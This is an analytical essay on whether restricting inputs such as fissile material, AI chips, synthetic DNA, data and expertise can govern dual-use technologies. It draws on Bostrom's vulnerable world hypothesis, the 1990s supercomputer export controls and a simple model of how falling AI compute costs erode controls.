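# Governing a Dual-Use Technology by Restricting Its Inputs: What Controls on Materials, Chips, Data and Expertise Can and Cannot Do

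## What it means to govern a technology through its inputs

An input control restricts something people need to make a technology, rather than the finished product or its use. Governments restrict enriched uranium, the chemicals used to make nerve agents and, since October 2022, the most advanced computer chips for artificial intelligence (AI).

Restricting inputs suits some technologies far better than others. A nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which few organisations can produce, so a government that wants to keep bombs from its enemies can monitor enrichment plants and shipments. Encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them, needs a computer and a published method. Because the method is text and any computer will do, a government trying to keep strong encryption from its enemies has almost nothing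 to monitor.

Most of the technologies that now worry governments depend partly on scarce inputs, like the material for an atomic bomb, and partly on inputs anyone can copy, like the code for an encryption program. The scarce inputs may not stay scarce. People have asked since the atomic bomb whether restricting such inputs can govern a powerful technology or only delay its spread, and AI has revived the question.

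### Inputs, outputs and uses

A rule can apply to a technology's inputs, its output or its use. Inputs are the materials, machines, data and trained people that go into making it. The output is the finished product, such as a warhead or a trained AI model. Use is what somebody then does with it.

Nuclear law restricts outputs, inputs and uses. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 restricts outputs by having states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any. It also restricts inputs through Article III, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) summarises as barring members from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that fall short of the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and audits their material. The Outer Space Treaty restricts a use. Klyman and Piliero (2024) point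 out in *AI and the A-bomb* that it lets states develop powerful capabilities but forbids them to station nuclear weapons in space. They favour rules of this sort wherever a technology has spread too far to contain. They also cite the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which governs how the two navies behave near each other but not which ships they build, so new ships do not make it obsolete.

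Governments restrict a technology's inputs mostly because they want to act before harm occurs. In most industries the state can wait until a product exists, then block its sale if it fails a standard or hold the manufacturer liable if something goes wrong, as Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Waiting works badly when one misuse could kill thousands of people and the culprit does not care about the penalty. Sastry and colleagues say states already regulate nuclear material and the precursors of chemical weapons because misuse could be so severe, and they think the same reasoning applies to AI. Once a model exists, its owner can copy it, thieves can steal it, and each copy runs on fairly little hardware, so a regulator who starts at the point of use has to find every copy. Training a leading model often takes thousands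 of specialised chips in a large, power-hungry data centre, which is much easier to find.

Inputs also tend to have fewer sellers than outputs have users. A chokepoint is a step in production that depends on one or a few suppliers and has no ready substitute. The Taiwanese firm TSMC, for example, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Whoever has leverage over those two companies can affect every AI developer without dealing with each one directly. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) explains the limit of this leverage in terms of cartels: a group of exporters can deny a good to outsiders only if outsiders cannot get it elsewhere.

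Suppliers can attach conditions to sales as well as refuse them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" under which countries that track their advanced chips and submit to safeguards may buy them in large quantities.

### Against whom, for how long, up to what level

Any such rule also burdens honest buyers, because dual-use technologies have both beneficial and harmful uses. (*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses the term more narrowly, for technologies with both civilian and military applications.) The burden is lighter where some step in production separates the two uses. Klyman and Piliero find such a step in nuclear energy. A power station can run on imported fuel without its owner ever enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States pursues arrangements on that basis with nearly 50 countries.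 The separation is less clear than they suggest, since the centrifuges that produce reactor fuel can go on to produce bomb material, but it does exist. They see no similar separation in AI, where a system that helps chemists synthesise new drug compounds could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin.

Diffusion, the process by which more actors gain the ability to make or use a technology over time, works against every restriction. Engineers publish their results and change employers. Components get cheaper, and a state that cannot buy a machine may learn to build one. Containment is the attempt to resist diffusion by keeping a technology within a chosen set of actors, for a stated time or indefinitely.

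Whether containment works depends on whom it is meant to stop, for how long, and up to what level of capability. The United States kept the atomic bomb from the Soviet Union for four years. Yet more than seventy years after Hiroshima, Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) reported that no terrorist group or other non-state actor was believed ever to have had one. People who disagree about whether nuclear containment succeeded may therefore agree on the facts.

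The same confusion arises with chips. The 2022 American export controls target rival states, chiefly China. Hendrycks and colleagues use "nonproliferation" to mean keeping chips from terrorists and small pariah states. A rule could work well for one of these purposes and very badly for the other.

People most often leave out the level of capability that a policy targets. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. The frontier is the best that anyone can do at a given time, so it moves. A fixed capability is a set level of ability that matters however far the frontier has advanced. Her examples are an AI system good enough to help a novice hack the American power grid or engineer smallpox in a garage.

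The distinction matters because each new record-setting AI model takes more computing power to train than the last, while the computing power needed to match an old record falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip in a laptop only a couple of years later. Export controls might therefore reduce the number of groups that can assemble hundreds of thousands of leading chips, which is a frontier aim, but she calls them useless for stopping somebody from stacking eight chips in a basement.

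Only the frontier might matter if defenders with the best systems can beat attackers with older ones. Toner grants that this defense may work to some extent in some cases. It seems more likely to work against hacking than against disease, where somebody still has to manufacture the vaccine and get it to people.

Nuclear weapons are a fixed capability too. AI Frontiers stresses that even the oldest and crudest bomb transforms its owner's position in international politics, whereas the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Nuclear policy has been helped by the continued scarcity of the material needed for a bomb. Toner asks readers to imagine instead a world in which advances in weapon design keep lowering the amount of uranium, and the degree of enrichment, that a small bomb requires. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and large stockpiles, but would eventually scrutinise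 anyone who owned a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

### Bostrom's "easy nukes"

Bostrom had already imagined a world in which a nuclear weapon needs no scarce material. He begins with 12 September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read in his newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk, during which he conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Physicists later established that a weapon takes kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that it had taken a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery in the right arrangement.

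In Bostrom's thought experiment about an easily made nuclear weapon, secrecy fails first. Szilard cannot persuade his colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, which spreads the discovery. If the US government bans nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, the students and professors it has excluded will speculate about the reason, and some will guess right. Scientists abroad will make the discovery themselves. The remaining option is to control the ingredients, but no civilisation can do without metal. A state could ban glass and confiscate batteries, but broken panes would lie around for a long time and people would hide what they had. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, many cities burn while police raid private homes and execute people on the spot for possessing forbidden materials. In the pessimistic one, order collapses and factions fight civil wars with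 nuclear weapons.

Bostrom writes, "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard." Fissile material was already scarce when diplomats built the system of nuclear treaties. He therefore thinks restricting materials is a good way to deal with some threats, but does not help when the economy needs the ingredients in too many places or when they are already widespread by the time someone has the dangerous idea.

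People have some influence over this kind of luck. New research can end it, so Bostrom urges scientists not to work on laser enrichment of uranium, because any method that needs less energy or a smaller plant would remove a barrier to proliferation. Policy can also create a scarcity that nature did not provide. He suggests that a small number of closely monitored companies should sell synthetic DNA as a service, so that laboratories do not need to own the machines that make it.

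He draws a general conjecture from the thought experiment, which he calls the vulnerable world hypothesis. It holds that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals, no authority can reliably bind states, and people's motives vary widely. He defines devastation as a catastrophe at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade.

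The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it must be for civilization to survive. If five semi-skilled people could build a bomb of a few kilotons in a year, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen capable of killing billions in that time, one success would be enough to cause a global catastrophe, and someone would try. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if they could, whatever the punishment. That is over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. He argues that nobody has good grounds to be confident that his vulnerable world hypothesis is false, though he does not claim that it is true.

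### The remedies and the main objection to them

Bostrom considers four possible solutions. Giving up all technological development would require nearly ending invention everywhere, which he regards as a catastrophe in itself. He is more favourable to slowing dangerous research while speeding up protective research, though this does not solve the problem where defence stays harder than attack. Changing what people want also looks weak. He estimates that halving the number of would-be destroyers might cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows, even to within a factor of a hundred, how few of them could cause devastation with a new technology.

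He is left with preventive policing that could stop practically anyone, and global governance that could bind every state. In his deliberately extreme sketch of the policing, everybody wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, software reviews the feed, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He estimates that the scheme would cost around $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. A government would have to set it up in advance, since a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning.

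The main objection is that the remedy may be as bad as the threat, because a state that can stop any private act can also stop any opposition, perhaps permanently. Bostrom acknowledges this, writes of "turnkey totalitarianism", and leaves open whether his remedies are desirable all things considered. The economist Robin Hanson thought this response was inadequate. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post on a draft of Bostrom's paper, he argued that anyone who looks for new benefits of stronger government should look equally hard for new dangers. He added that he had yet to see a data series in which small groups grow more destructive over time. This last point is weaker than it sounds, because the hypothesis concerns a technology that nobody has invented yet, and the historical record could show no trend until somebody does.

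The astronomer Milan Ćirković takes the objection further, arguing in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule may itself produce people who want everything destroyed. The effect is named after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards beat her father to death. The novel and the scholarship on totalitarian movements that Ćirković cites are thin evidence, and he does not estimate the size of the effect. If the effect is real, though, universal surveillance would increase the number of people it is meant to catch.

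Input control looks mild compared with these remedies. Guarding stocks of fissile material does not require filming the population. Where the inputs are common, a government that insists on prevention has to watch people instead, which is a large part of why it matters so much whether scarce inputs stay scarce.

### Two opposed theses

The case for input control is strongest when a capability is too destructive to leave to punishment after the fact, building it takes a physical input that is hard to produce, and a few states or firms hold the supply. Those suppliers can set terms for everyone else, including inspection. Knowledge can spread without defeating the control, because no one can build the capability without the input. The control can also work without being perfect, since a terrorist group that fails to buy or steal the input can hardly set up an industry to make it.

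Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, hold this view of AI. They call uranium "the linchpin of atomic power" because the states that held it could enforce rules and treaties and keep the bomb from spreading widely. They argue that AI chips are now similarly important strategically, and that governments should reliably know where the high-end ones are by monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and building location checks into the chips. In their view, rival powers have a reason to cooperate because none wants terrorists to have such a weapon. Beyond controlling hardware, they would protect trained models from theft and press AI companies to detect and refuse malicious requests.

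The opposing view is that diffusion eventually defeats any restriction on inputs. As methods improve, the same task requires less of the scarce input, until ordinary people own enough to do it. Restriction speeds this up because a shortage rewards anyone who finds a substitute. AI Frontiers concludes that export controls give the country imposing them some time before its competitors catch up. Meanwhile, the authorities have more people and objects to track, so enforcement becomes both more intrusive and less effective.

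Toner holds this view only about fixed AI capabilities. She shares most of the premises of Hendrycks and colleagues, including that advanced AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier, that somebody will attempt them, and that society is not ready. But she rejects indefinite denial as the answer. She thinks nonproliferation is the wrong approach to misuse beyond a couple of years, and that the time gained by delay should be used to build defences. Her dispute with Hendrycks and colleagues is therefore less about how scarce advanced chips are today than about how many of them an attacker will need a few years from now.

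## What makes an input controllable

An input needs more than scarcity to be controllable. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium because both are scarce. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that make computing power easier to govern than AI developers' other inputs: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply-chain concentration. Two more properties matter at least as much for inputs in general. One is necessity, meaning that nobody can reach the dangerous capability without the input. The other is whether an outsider can tell harmful use from harmless use.

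### Finding, withholding and counting

Detectability is how easily an outsider can find an input or notice somebody using it. Large AI clusters are hard to hide. Sastry and colleagues cite an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling and networking. A building that size needs permits and a large power supply, and satellites can photograph it.

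An inspector who finds a data centre would still need the owner's records to know whether anyone was training a dangerous model there, because most data centres also handle ordinary work. Developers might also learn to spread training across many smaller sites. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think visibility is probably high while leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change. If a government cannot detect an input, it cannot know when somebody has broken a rule restricting it, so the rule restrains only people willing to obey it.

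An input is excludable if its holder can stop others from using it. Whoever has a chip can unplug it, and a hacker who breaks into a data centre loses access once the operator notices. Published data and algorithms are not excludable, because removing the original leaves every copy in circulation. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Sastry and colleagues worry that restricting such information handicaps law-abiding developers while lawbreakers ignore the rules.

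An input is easier to control if it can be measured, because a government usually has to set a limit on it. Officials can count chips and rate them by speed, memory and how fast they exchange data, then require a licence above some figure. They have no comparable way to rate scientists. Citation counts vary between fields and favour older researchers, so if a rule restricted the movement of "leading" researchers, officials would have to guess whom it covered. Without a good measure, a government must either restrict everybody or decide case by case.

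When a supply chain is concentrated, a government has fewer companies to supervise. If there are many independent suppliers, a buyer refused by one can go to another. TSMC and ASML dominate manufacturing, and Sastry and colleagues report that Nvidia had over 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, because the most advanced lithography machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

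Governments do not always want these markets to be concentrated, though. Sastry and colleagues note that competition authorities have explored ways to bring in more competitors. If they succeeded, they would weaken the chokepoint that export controls depend on.

### Doing without the input

Controlling an input achieves little if people can get the same result without it. Sastry and colleagues therefore begin their case for governing chips with evidence that leading AI developers need enormous numbers of them. The computing power used to train notable AI systems doubled roughly every six months, growing by a factor of about 350 million over 13 years. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so developers achieved most of the growth by spending more on chips. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, either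 had a lot of computing power or had large grants from organisations that did.

This evidence concerns general-purpose systems at the frontier. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that specialised systems have performed impressively with much less computing power, and they list small models with dangerous capabilities among the limits of their approach. Chips may therefore be necessary for building the world's best general model but not for building a narrow one that helps with a particular weapon.

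People tend to use the best tool they can afford, so it is easy to overestimate how necessary an input is. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study of American export controls on supercomputers, distinguished between the computer engineers used for a task and the least powerful one that would have been adequate. It found that engineers could have designed the F-22 fighter without a supercomputer. Denying a rival supercomputers would therefore not have stopped it from doing the same calculations.

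Goodman and colleagues point out that a design for a fighter plane is of little use to a country that cannot manufacture the plane. When a weapon needs several inputs, a government can restrict the one that is easiest to control. It gains little by restricting an input that the target could not use anyway.

### Telling harmful use from harmless use

Political scientists who study arms control analyse dual-use technologies by two variables, distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It is high if the military version looks different, is made differently or is kept in different places, and if civilian equipment takes a long time to convert. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

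Inspections are more necessary when distinguishability is low, because outsiders cannot see cheating from a distance. But high integration makes them more dangerous for the host country, since inspectors may learn about weapons and industries the agreement does not cover.

Military and civilian versions of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with long-range rockets. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space and missile programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the two countries kept their missiles in hardened silos, while space rockets were larger and still took off from well-known launch centres. American intelligence could now tell them apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections. The two countries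 then agreed limits on long-range missiles. They had other reasons to agree by then, including rough parity in their forces, but they no longer had to resolve the dispute over inspecting space programmes.

Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, but the technology is not closely integrated with the rest of a state's military and economy. An enrichment plant can serve either use, so inspectors have to go inside and check. States have tolerated these visits partly because the inspectors learn little about their tanks, aircraft or other industries.

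Satellite technology became difficult to control because its peaceful and military uses were hard to tell apart and inspections would have revealed too much. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. By the 1980s armies used satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses used them for shipping and surveying. Verifying a ban on anti-satellite weapons would have required inspections that exposed these military and commercial systems, and American and Soviet negotiators failed to agree on a ban in three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989. AI probably resembles satellites more than nuclear power. A military AI system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, and few governments or companies would let a rival read that code.

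These examples are treaties between rivals. An exporter has more leverage over its customers, and the United States used it when selling supercomputers. Depending on the destination, a buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance, audits of how the machine had been used or limits on who could use it. A Cray supercomputer installed at India's weather bureau in 1986 came with safeguards that kept the country's other scientists from using it. Conditions like these can allow forecasting while preventing weapons research, but they also make the product worse for honest buyers and give them more reason to look for an alternative.

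### The supercomputer controls

American controls on supercomputers show what happens as an input loses these properties. Until the mid-1980s, the United States controlled the export of nearly all computers to communist countries. Goodman and colleagues judged that the controls had worked remarkably well for the most powerful machines. They knew of few cases in which an adversary secretly obtained and used one during the Cold War. Only a few firms made these machines, which cost tens of millions of dollars and had to be installed and repaired by the manufacturer's staff.

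Companies around the world made millions of personal computers, and in January 1985 the US government gave up trying to control models such as the IBM PC-XT. It concentrated on the top of the market, where Japanese companies had begun to make competitive supercomputers. The United States could no longer deny supercomputers to anyone by itself, so in 1984 it agreed with Japan to regulate exports jointly.

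At first the two governments kept a list of the ten or so fastest computers. Later they set a numerical speed threshold, above which a sale required special licences and safeguards. They initially set it in Mflops, or millions of calculations per second on numbers with decimal points. In 1991 they switched to MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second, which gives similar figures but covers more kinds of computer.

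| Date | Level | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From 1984 | 100 Mflops | Unpublished level above which controls applied to new machines |
| December 1988 | 160 Mflops | First published proposal, equal to the peak speed of the Cray-1 |
| January 1990 | 100, 150 and 300 Mflops | Revised proposal, with safeguards depending mainly on the destination |
| June 1991 | 195 MTOPS | Agreed with Japan |
| September 1993 | 2,000 MTOPS | Proposed by the Clinton administration |
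| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Adopted after negotiations with Japan |

The thresholds kept falling behind the industry. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) already called fixed supercomputer thresholds obsolete. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in 1993, an employee asked him to raise the threshold because the company was now building desktop workstations that exceeded it.

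### A floor and a ceiling

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this bargaining with a test that officials could repeat every year. They began with the premises that some important military problems require high-performance computers, that some hostile countries can use the results, and that the computers have features that allow effective control. The policy has no purpose if either of the first two premises is false, and it cannot work if the third is false.

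They derived a range of sensible thresholds from these premises. The bottom of the range is the controllability floor, the level of performance so widely available that restricting it no longer works. They set it at the speed of the fastest computer that exporters could not keep track of or the fastest one that the target countries already had, whichever was higher. The top of the range is the least computing power that the feared uses require. A threshold below the floor burdens sellers without stopping determined buyers, and one above the top allows uses that the policy is meant to prevent. If the floor rises past what every feared use requires, no threshold makes sense.

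Finding the floor takes judgment, because a government could control almost any machine if it spent enough on tracking it. Goodman and colleagues looked at how small and cheap a computer was, how many units were in use, whether dealers sold it and whether owners resold it. A manufacturer can easily track a dozen machines, but companies gave estimates ranging from about 200 to several thousand for the number at which tracking became difficult.

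Upgrades were a particular problem. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor computer for $128,000 and an eighteen-processor version for $1.2 million. A customer could buy a small machine that fell below the threshold, switch it off, insert more processor boards and restart it as a large one, without anyone from the company present. Goodman and colleagues assumed that machines of this type became uncontrollable about two years after they first went on sale, when many were in use and a second-hand market had developed.

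To find the top of the range, they interviewed people who ran military programs and asked for the smallest computer that could do each job. They also used Pentagon data on about 700 applications. One group of feared uses, including processing certain radar images, needed at least about 7,000 MTOPS. A second group, including detailed weather forecasts for military operations, needed at least about 10,000.

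They put the floor in mid-1995 at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. A threshold between 5,000 and 7,000 would therefore have been enforceable and protected both groups. The threshold in force was 1,500, about a third of the floor, so the government was requiring special licences for computers whose spread it could not control.

The range was also narrowing. Goodman and colleagues expected the floor to reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. That would put the first group of uses beyond control within about two years, and the second group would begin to follow before 2000. They expected new applications that would need still faster machines, but were unsure whether the applications they had examined justified controls as strongly as nuclear weapons and codebreaking had during the Cold War. By 1995, they wrote, the computing power needed to design a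 working nuclear weapon was already uncontrollable.

These figures were rough because the whole study took about three months. Its main uncertainties suggest that the real range was even narrower. If popular machines became uncontrollable after one year instead of two, the floor was higher. If scientists with poor computers wrote more efficient programs than their American counterparts, as people often claimed, the feared uses required less computing power than the interviews implied.

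### Ordinary processors catch up

The floor rose so fast because supercomputers and ordinary computers increasingly used the same parts. Developing a new processor cost billions of dollars, and only the personal computer and workstation markets were large enough to recoup that, so supercomputer makers started buying processors designed for workstations. Cray's T3D, for instance, used Digital Equipment Corporation's Alpha processor.

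Workstations improved just as quickly. By 1995, a single-processor workstation could match a single-processor supercomputer of the late 1980s. Manufacturers had also begun to build workstations with several processors sharing one memory, and the performance of these machines rose about a hundredfold in three years. These multiprocessor workstations set the floor in the 1995 study.

Customers could go further by connecting separate workstations into a cluster. They needed only ordinary machines, a commercial network and free software, none of which a government could realistically restrict. Many office workstations already sat idle at night. Some studies found that clusters of about 16 workstations could match more integrated computers on many tasks.

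Clusters were weaker on some tasks because their network connections were 10 to 100 times worse than the links inside a tightly built machine. This hardly mattered for analysing a large set of images, since each workstation could process its own share and report back. But in weather forecasting, conditions in one place depend on conditions nearby, so processors must exchange results constantly, and on a slow network they spend much of their time waiting. Goodman and colleagues therefore did not use clusters to set the floor, although they considered most clusters uncontrollable. They also saw that better networks were narrowing the gap. The Congressional Research Service's later *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* defines a high-performance computer as either a single machine or a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers.

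Clusters also exposed a weakness in the unit of measurement, MTOPS, which mostly reflected how fast a computer could do arithmetic. It ignored memory size and took little account of the connections between processors, so two machines with the same rating could differ greatly in what they could do. There was no approved way to calculate a rating for a cluster. Computing power was easy to quantify, but the official rating was a poor guide to whether a buyer could carry out a particular military task.

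According to Georgia Tech's description of the study, *Building on the Basics* became much of the basis for the export policy changes that Clinton announced in October 1995. In a later study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer asked whether the three premises would still hold at the end of the century. When the Commerce Department announced the results in 1998, it highlighted the finding that the technology was "evolving at an astounding rate".

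### Seven inputs compared

The table below rates seven inputs on the six properties, with "high" always meaning that the property favours control. For AI chips, training data, model weights and expertise, the ratings on the first four properties come from Sastry and colleagues (February 2024). The other ratings are judgments, and several could reasonably be one step higher or lower.

The ratings should not be added up, because some weaknesses are easier to repair than others. An exporter can partly make up for low distinguishability by inspecting buyers or refusing whole countries, but nothing makes up for low necessity, since a buyer with another route can ignore the control. Fissile material rates best overall mainly because every nuclear bomb needs it. AI chips rate at least as well on the first four properties, but their necessity depends on whether the aim is to limit the most advanced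 AI systems or to prevent a fixed level of capability, which takes fewer chips to reach each year.

| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Supply concentration | Necessity | Distinguishability of harmful use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Medium: production plants are conspicuous, but a bomb's worth is small enough to smuggle | High: guards can lock it up | High: inspectors can weigh it and measure its enrichment | High: few states and firms produce it | High: every known type of nuclear bomb needs it | Medium: ordinary reactor fuel is too weakly enriched for a bomb, but some research reactors use bomb-grade uranium |
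| Enrichment machines | Medium: a centrifuge plant can fit inside an ordinary industrial building | Medium: sellers can withhold machines, but buyers can copy designs | High: inspectors can count machines and estimate their output | Medium: few firms sell them, but several states have built their own | Medium: plutonium offers another route to a bomb | Low: the same machines can make reactor fuel or bomb material |
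| AI chips | High: large clusters need big buildings and a lot of power | High: whoever holds a chip can deny others its use | High: officials can count chips and rate their performance | High: a few firms dominate design and manufacture | Medium: essential at the frontier, less so for matching older systems | Low: the same chips serve medical and military research |
| Synthetic DNA | Medium: sellers see the orders, but one vial looks like another | Medium: sellers can refuse an order, but some laboratories own synthesis machines | Medium: length and sequence are measurable, but danger does not depend on quantity | Medium: specialist firms make much of it, in many countries | Medium: an attacker might obtain a natural sample of a pathogen instead | Medium: software can spot sequences from known pathogens, but vaccine researchers order them too |
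| Training data | Low: copies look like any other computer files | Medium: owners can protect private data but cannot recall published data | Medium: size is easy to measure, usefulness is not | Low: it comes from countless sources | Medium: every model needs data, but one collection can often replace another | Low: the same data can train helpful and harmful models |
| Model weights | Low: a copy can run on fairly little hardware | Medium: the developer can guard them until somebody steals or releases them | Low: file size is a poor guide to what a model can do | High: few organisations train leading models | Medium: another model of similar ability will often do | Low: the same model can help a drug designer or a poisoner |
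| Expertise | Medium: jobs and publications are visible, but private knowledge is not | Medium: visas and contracts can restrict people, within the limits of civil liberties | Low: citation counts and similar measures are unreliable | Medium: specialists gather in certain firms and universities | Medium: somebody needs it, but instructions and software can replace part of it | Low: vaccine and weapons research use many of the same skills |

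## How diffusion wears a control down

The number of chips needed to match a given AI system falls every year, and how fast it falls determines how long a government can keep a capability from anyone by restricting chips. The supercomputer controls of the 1990s weakened mainly because processors got cheaper. In AI, better software seems to matter more.

### Two effects of falling costs

In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to classify ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 93 per cent accuracy. By 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute falls like this to chipmakers selling more calculations per dollar and researchers finding algorithms that need fewer calculations for the same result.

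Their model has two steps. An investment of i dollars buys a computing budget b = f_h(i), where f_h depends on hardware prices. That budget produces an AI model with performance p = f_a(b), where f_a depends on the quality of the algorithms. The combined function, p = f_c(i), converts dollars into performance. They call f_c compute efficiency, and it rises every year because hardware and algorithms both improve.

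When f_c rises, a given level of performance costs less, so more people can reach it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. The same budget also buys better performance than before, which they call the performance effect. Falling costs therefore help the leaders as well as everyone behind them.

Pilz and colleagues follow an imaginary "Capability X" through three groups: large investors at the frontier, companies with moderate budgets, and individuals or academics with very little money. The large investors get it first, then the companies, and eventually the individuals and academics. By then, the large investors have moved on to something better. A regulator who wants early warning of a dangerous capability can therefore watch a handful of organisations. Pilz and colleagues think that overseeing these organisations can address the most severe risks "at least for a time".

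The developers who spend the most may not be the first to reach some dangerous capabilities. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much computation as GPT-3, and Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon.

The simplest version of the model assumes that each group's spending stays constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that people use only AI models they have trained themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax these assumptions. Leading companies have increased their spending much faster than others and become more secretive about their algorithms, which lengthens their lead, though companies that publish their models shorten it. A lead can also stop mattering. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best program has almost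 no advantage over an ordinary one.

### How much time a control adds

A little algebra turns the access effect into a delay. Suppose a capability costs C dollars when somebody first achieves it, and the cost then falls by a factor of g each year. After t years it costs C/g^t. An actor with a budget of B dollars can afford it once the cost has fallen to B, which happens when

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

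where ln is the natural logarithm. Now suppose an input control multiplies this actor's cost by k, perhaps because the actor has to pay smugglers or use worse chips. The starting cost becomes kC, and the actor has to wait an extra

ln(k) / ln(g)

years. The table below applies this to a capability that first costs $1 billion, an actor with $10 million, and a control that quadruples the actor's cost. The figures are illustrative arithmetic, not forecasts.

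| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Wait without a control | Extra wait if the control quadruples the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 times | 94 years | 28 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 1.3 years |
| 6 times | 2.6 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 times | 2.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 0.3 years |

At g = 6, the billion-dollar capability costs about $167 million after one year, $28 million after two and $4.6 million after three. After five years it costs roughly $130,000, which many people could raise.

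Stricter enforcement helps less than one might expect. To double the extra wait, a government has to square k, so a control that raised the actor's cost fourfold would have to raise it sixteenfold. At g = 6, adding five years to the wait would require multiplying the cost by 7,776, and a government attempting that might as well aim for complete denial.

The first row of the table shows why people who study nuclear weapons and people who study AI can have such different intuitions about controls. If costs barely fall, even a leaky control that only makes the input more expensive can delay an actor by decades. At g = 1, an actor that cannot afford the capability today never will unless its budget grows. Fissile material is closer to this case, since bomb-makers still need kilograms of it despite improvements in design.

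The formula assumes that g, B and k stay constant, but any of them can change. If the actor's budget doubles every year, the effect is the same as doubling g, and the wait at g = 6 drops from 2.6 years to 1.9. Better smuggling routes or home-made chips would reduce k. The formula also treats money as the only obstacle. Training a large model also takes skilled engineers, so some actors will wait longer than the formula predicts.

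A control on chips might also slow the fall in cost itself. Computing power per dollar doubles about every two years, which cuts costs by a factor of only about 1.4 a year. If software also improves threefold a year, costs fall by a factor of about 4.2 a year, and the actor in the example waits 3.2 years. If a control kept that actor on old chips at old prices, only the software would improve, and the wait would be 4.2 years. This is a best case for the control, because it assumes the actor never gets a better chip.

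### One loss or a lasting lag

A control delays access to a fixed capability only once. Suppose a terrorist group needs an AI system of a certain standard to design a pathogen. At g = 6, the fourfold control in the example postpones the day the group can afford one from 2.6 years to 3.3. After that day, keeping the control in force will not take the capability away from the group, however long the government maintains it.

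Competition at the frontier is different because there is always a newer capability to delay. If g = 6, a rival that spends a quarter as much as the leader reaches each new level about nine months later. A control that quadruples the rival's costs increases the lag to about a year and a half for as long as the control holds. The rival still gets every capability, but at any given moment it is working with older AI than the leader's. That may matter a great deal to a government that fears losing a war or an economic race.

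The lag grows if the leader's spending increases faster than the rival's. *Our latest work*, from the research institute Epoch AI, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. At g = 6, fourfold growth would add about nine months every year to the lag of a rival with a constant budget. This estimate overstates the real effect, because these companies also spend heavily on serving customers, and their rivals' budgets are growing too.

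### How fast the cost of AI falls

Researchers disagree widely about g. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the training computation needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. Any single test becomes too easy for new models within a year or two, so they first combined 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale. They then examined three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta had trained the models in each family with the same methods and data, so differences in capability within a family should mostly reflect differences in computation.

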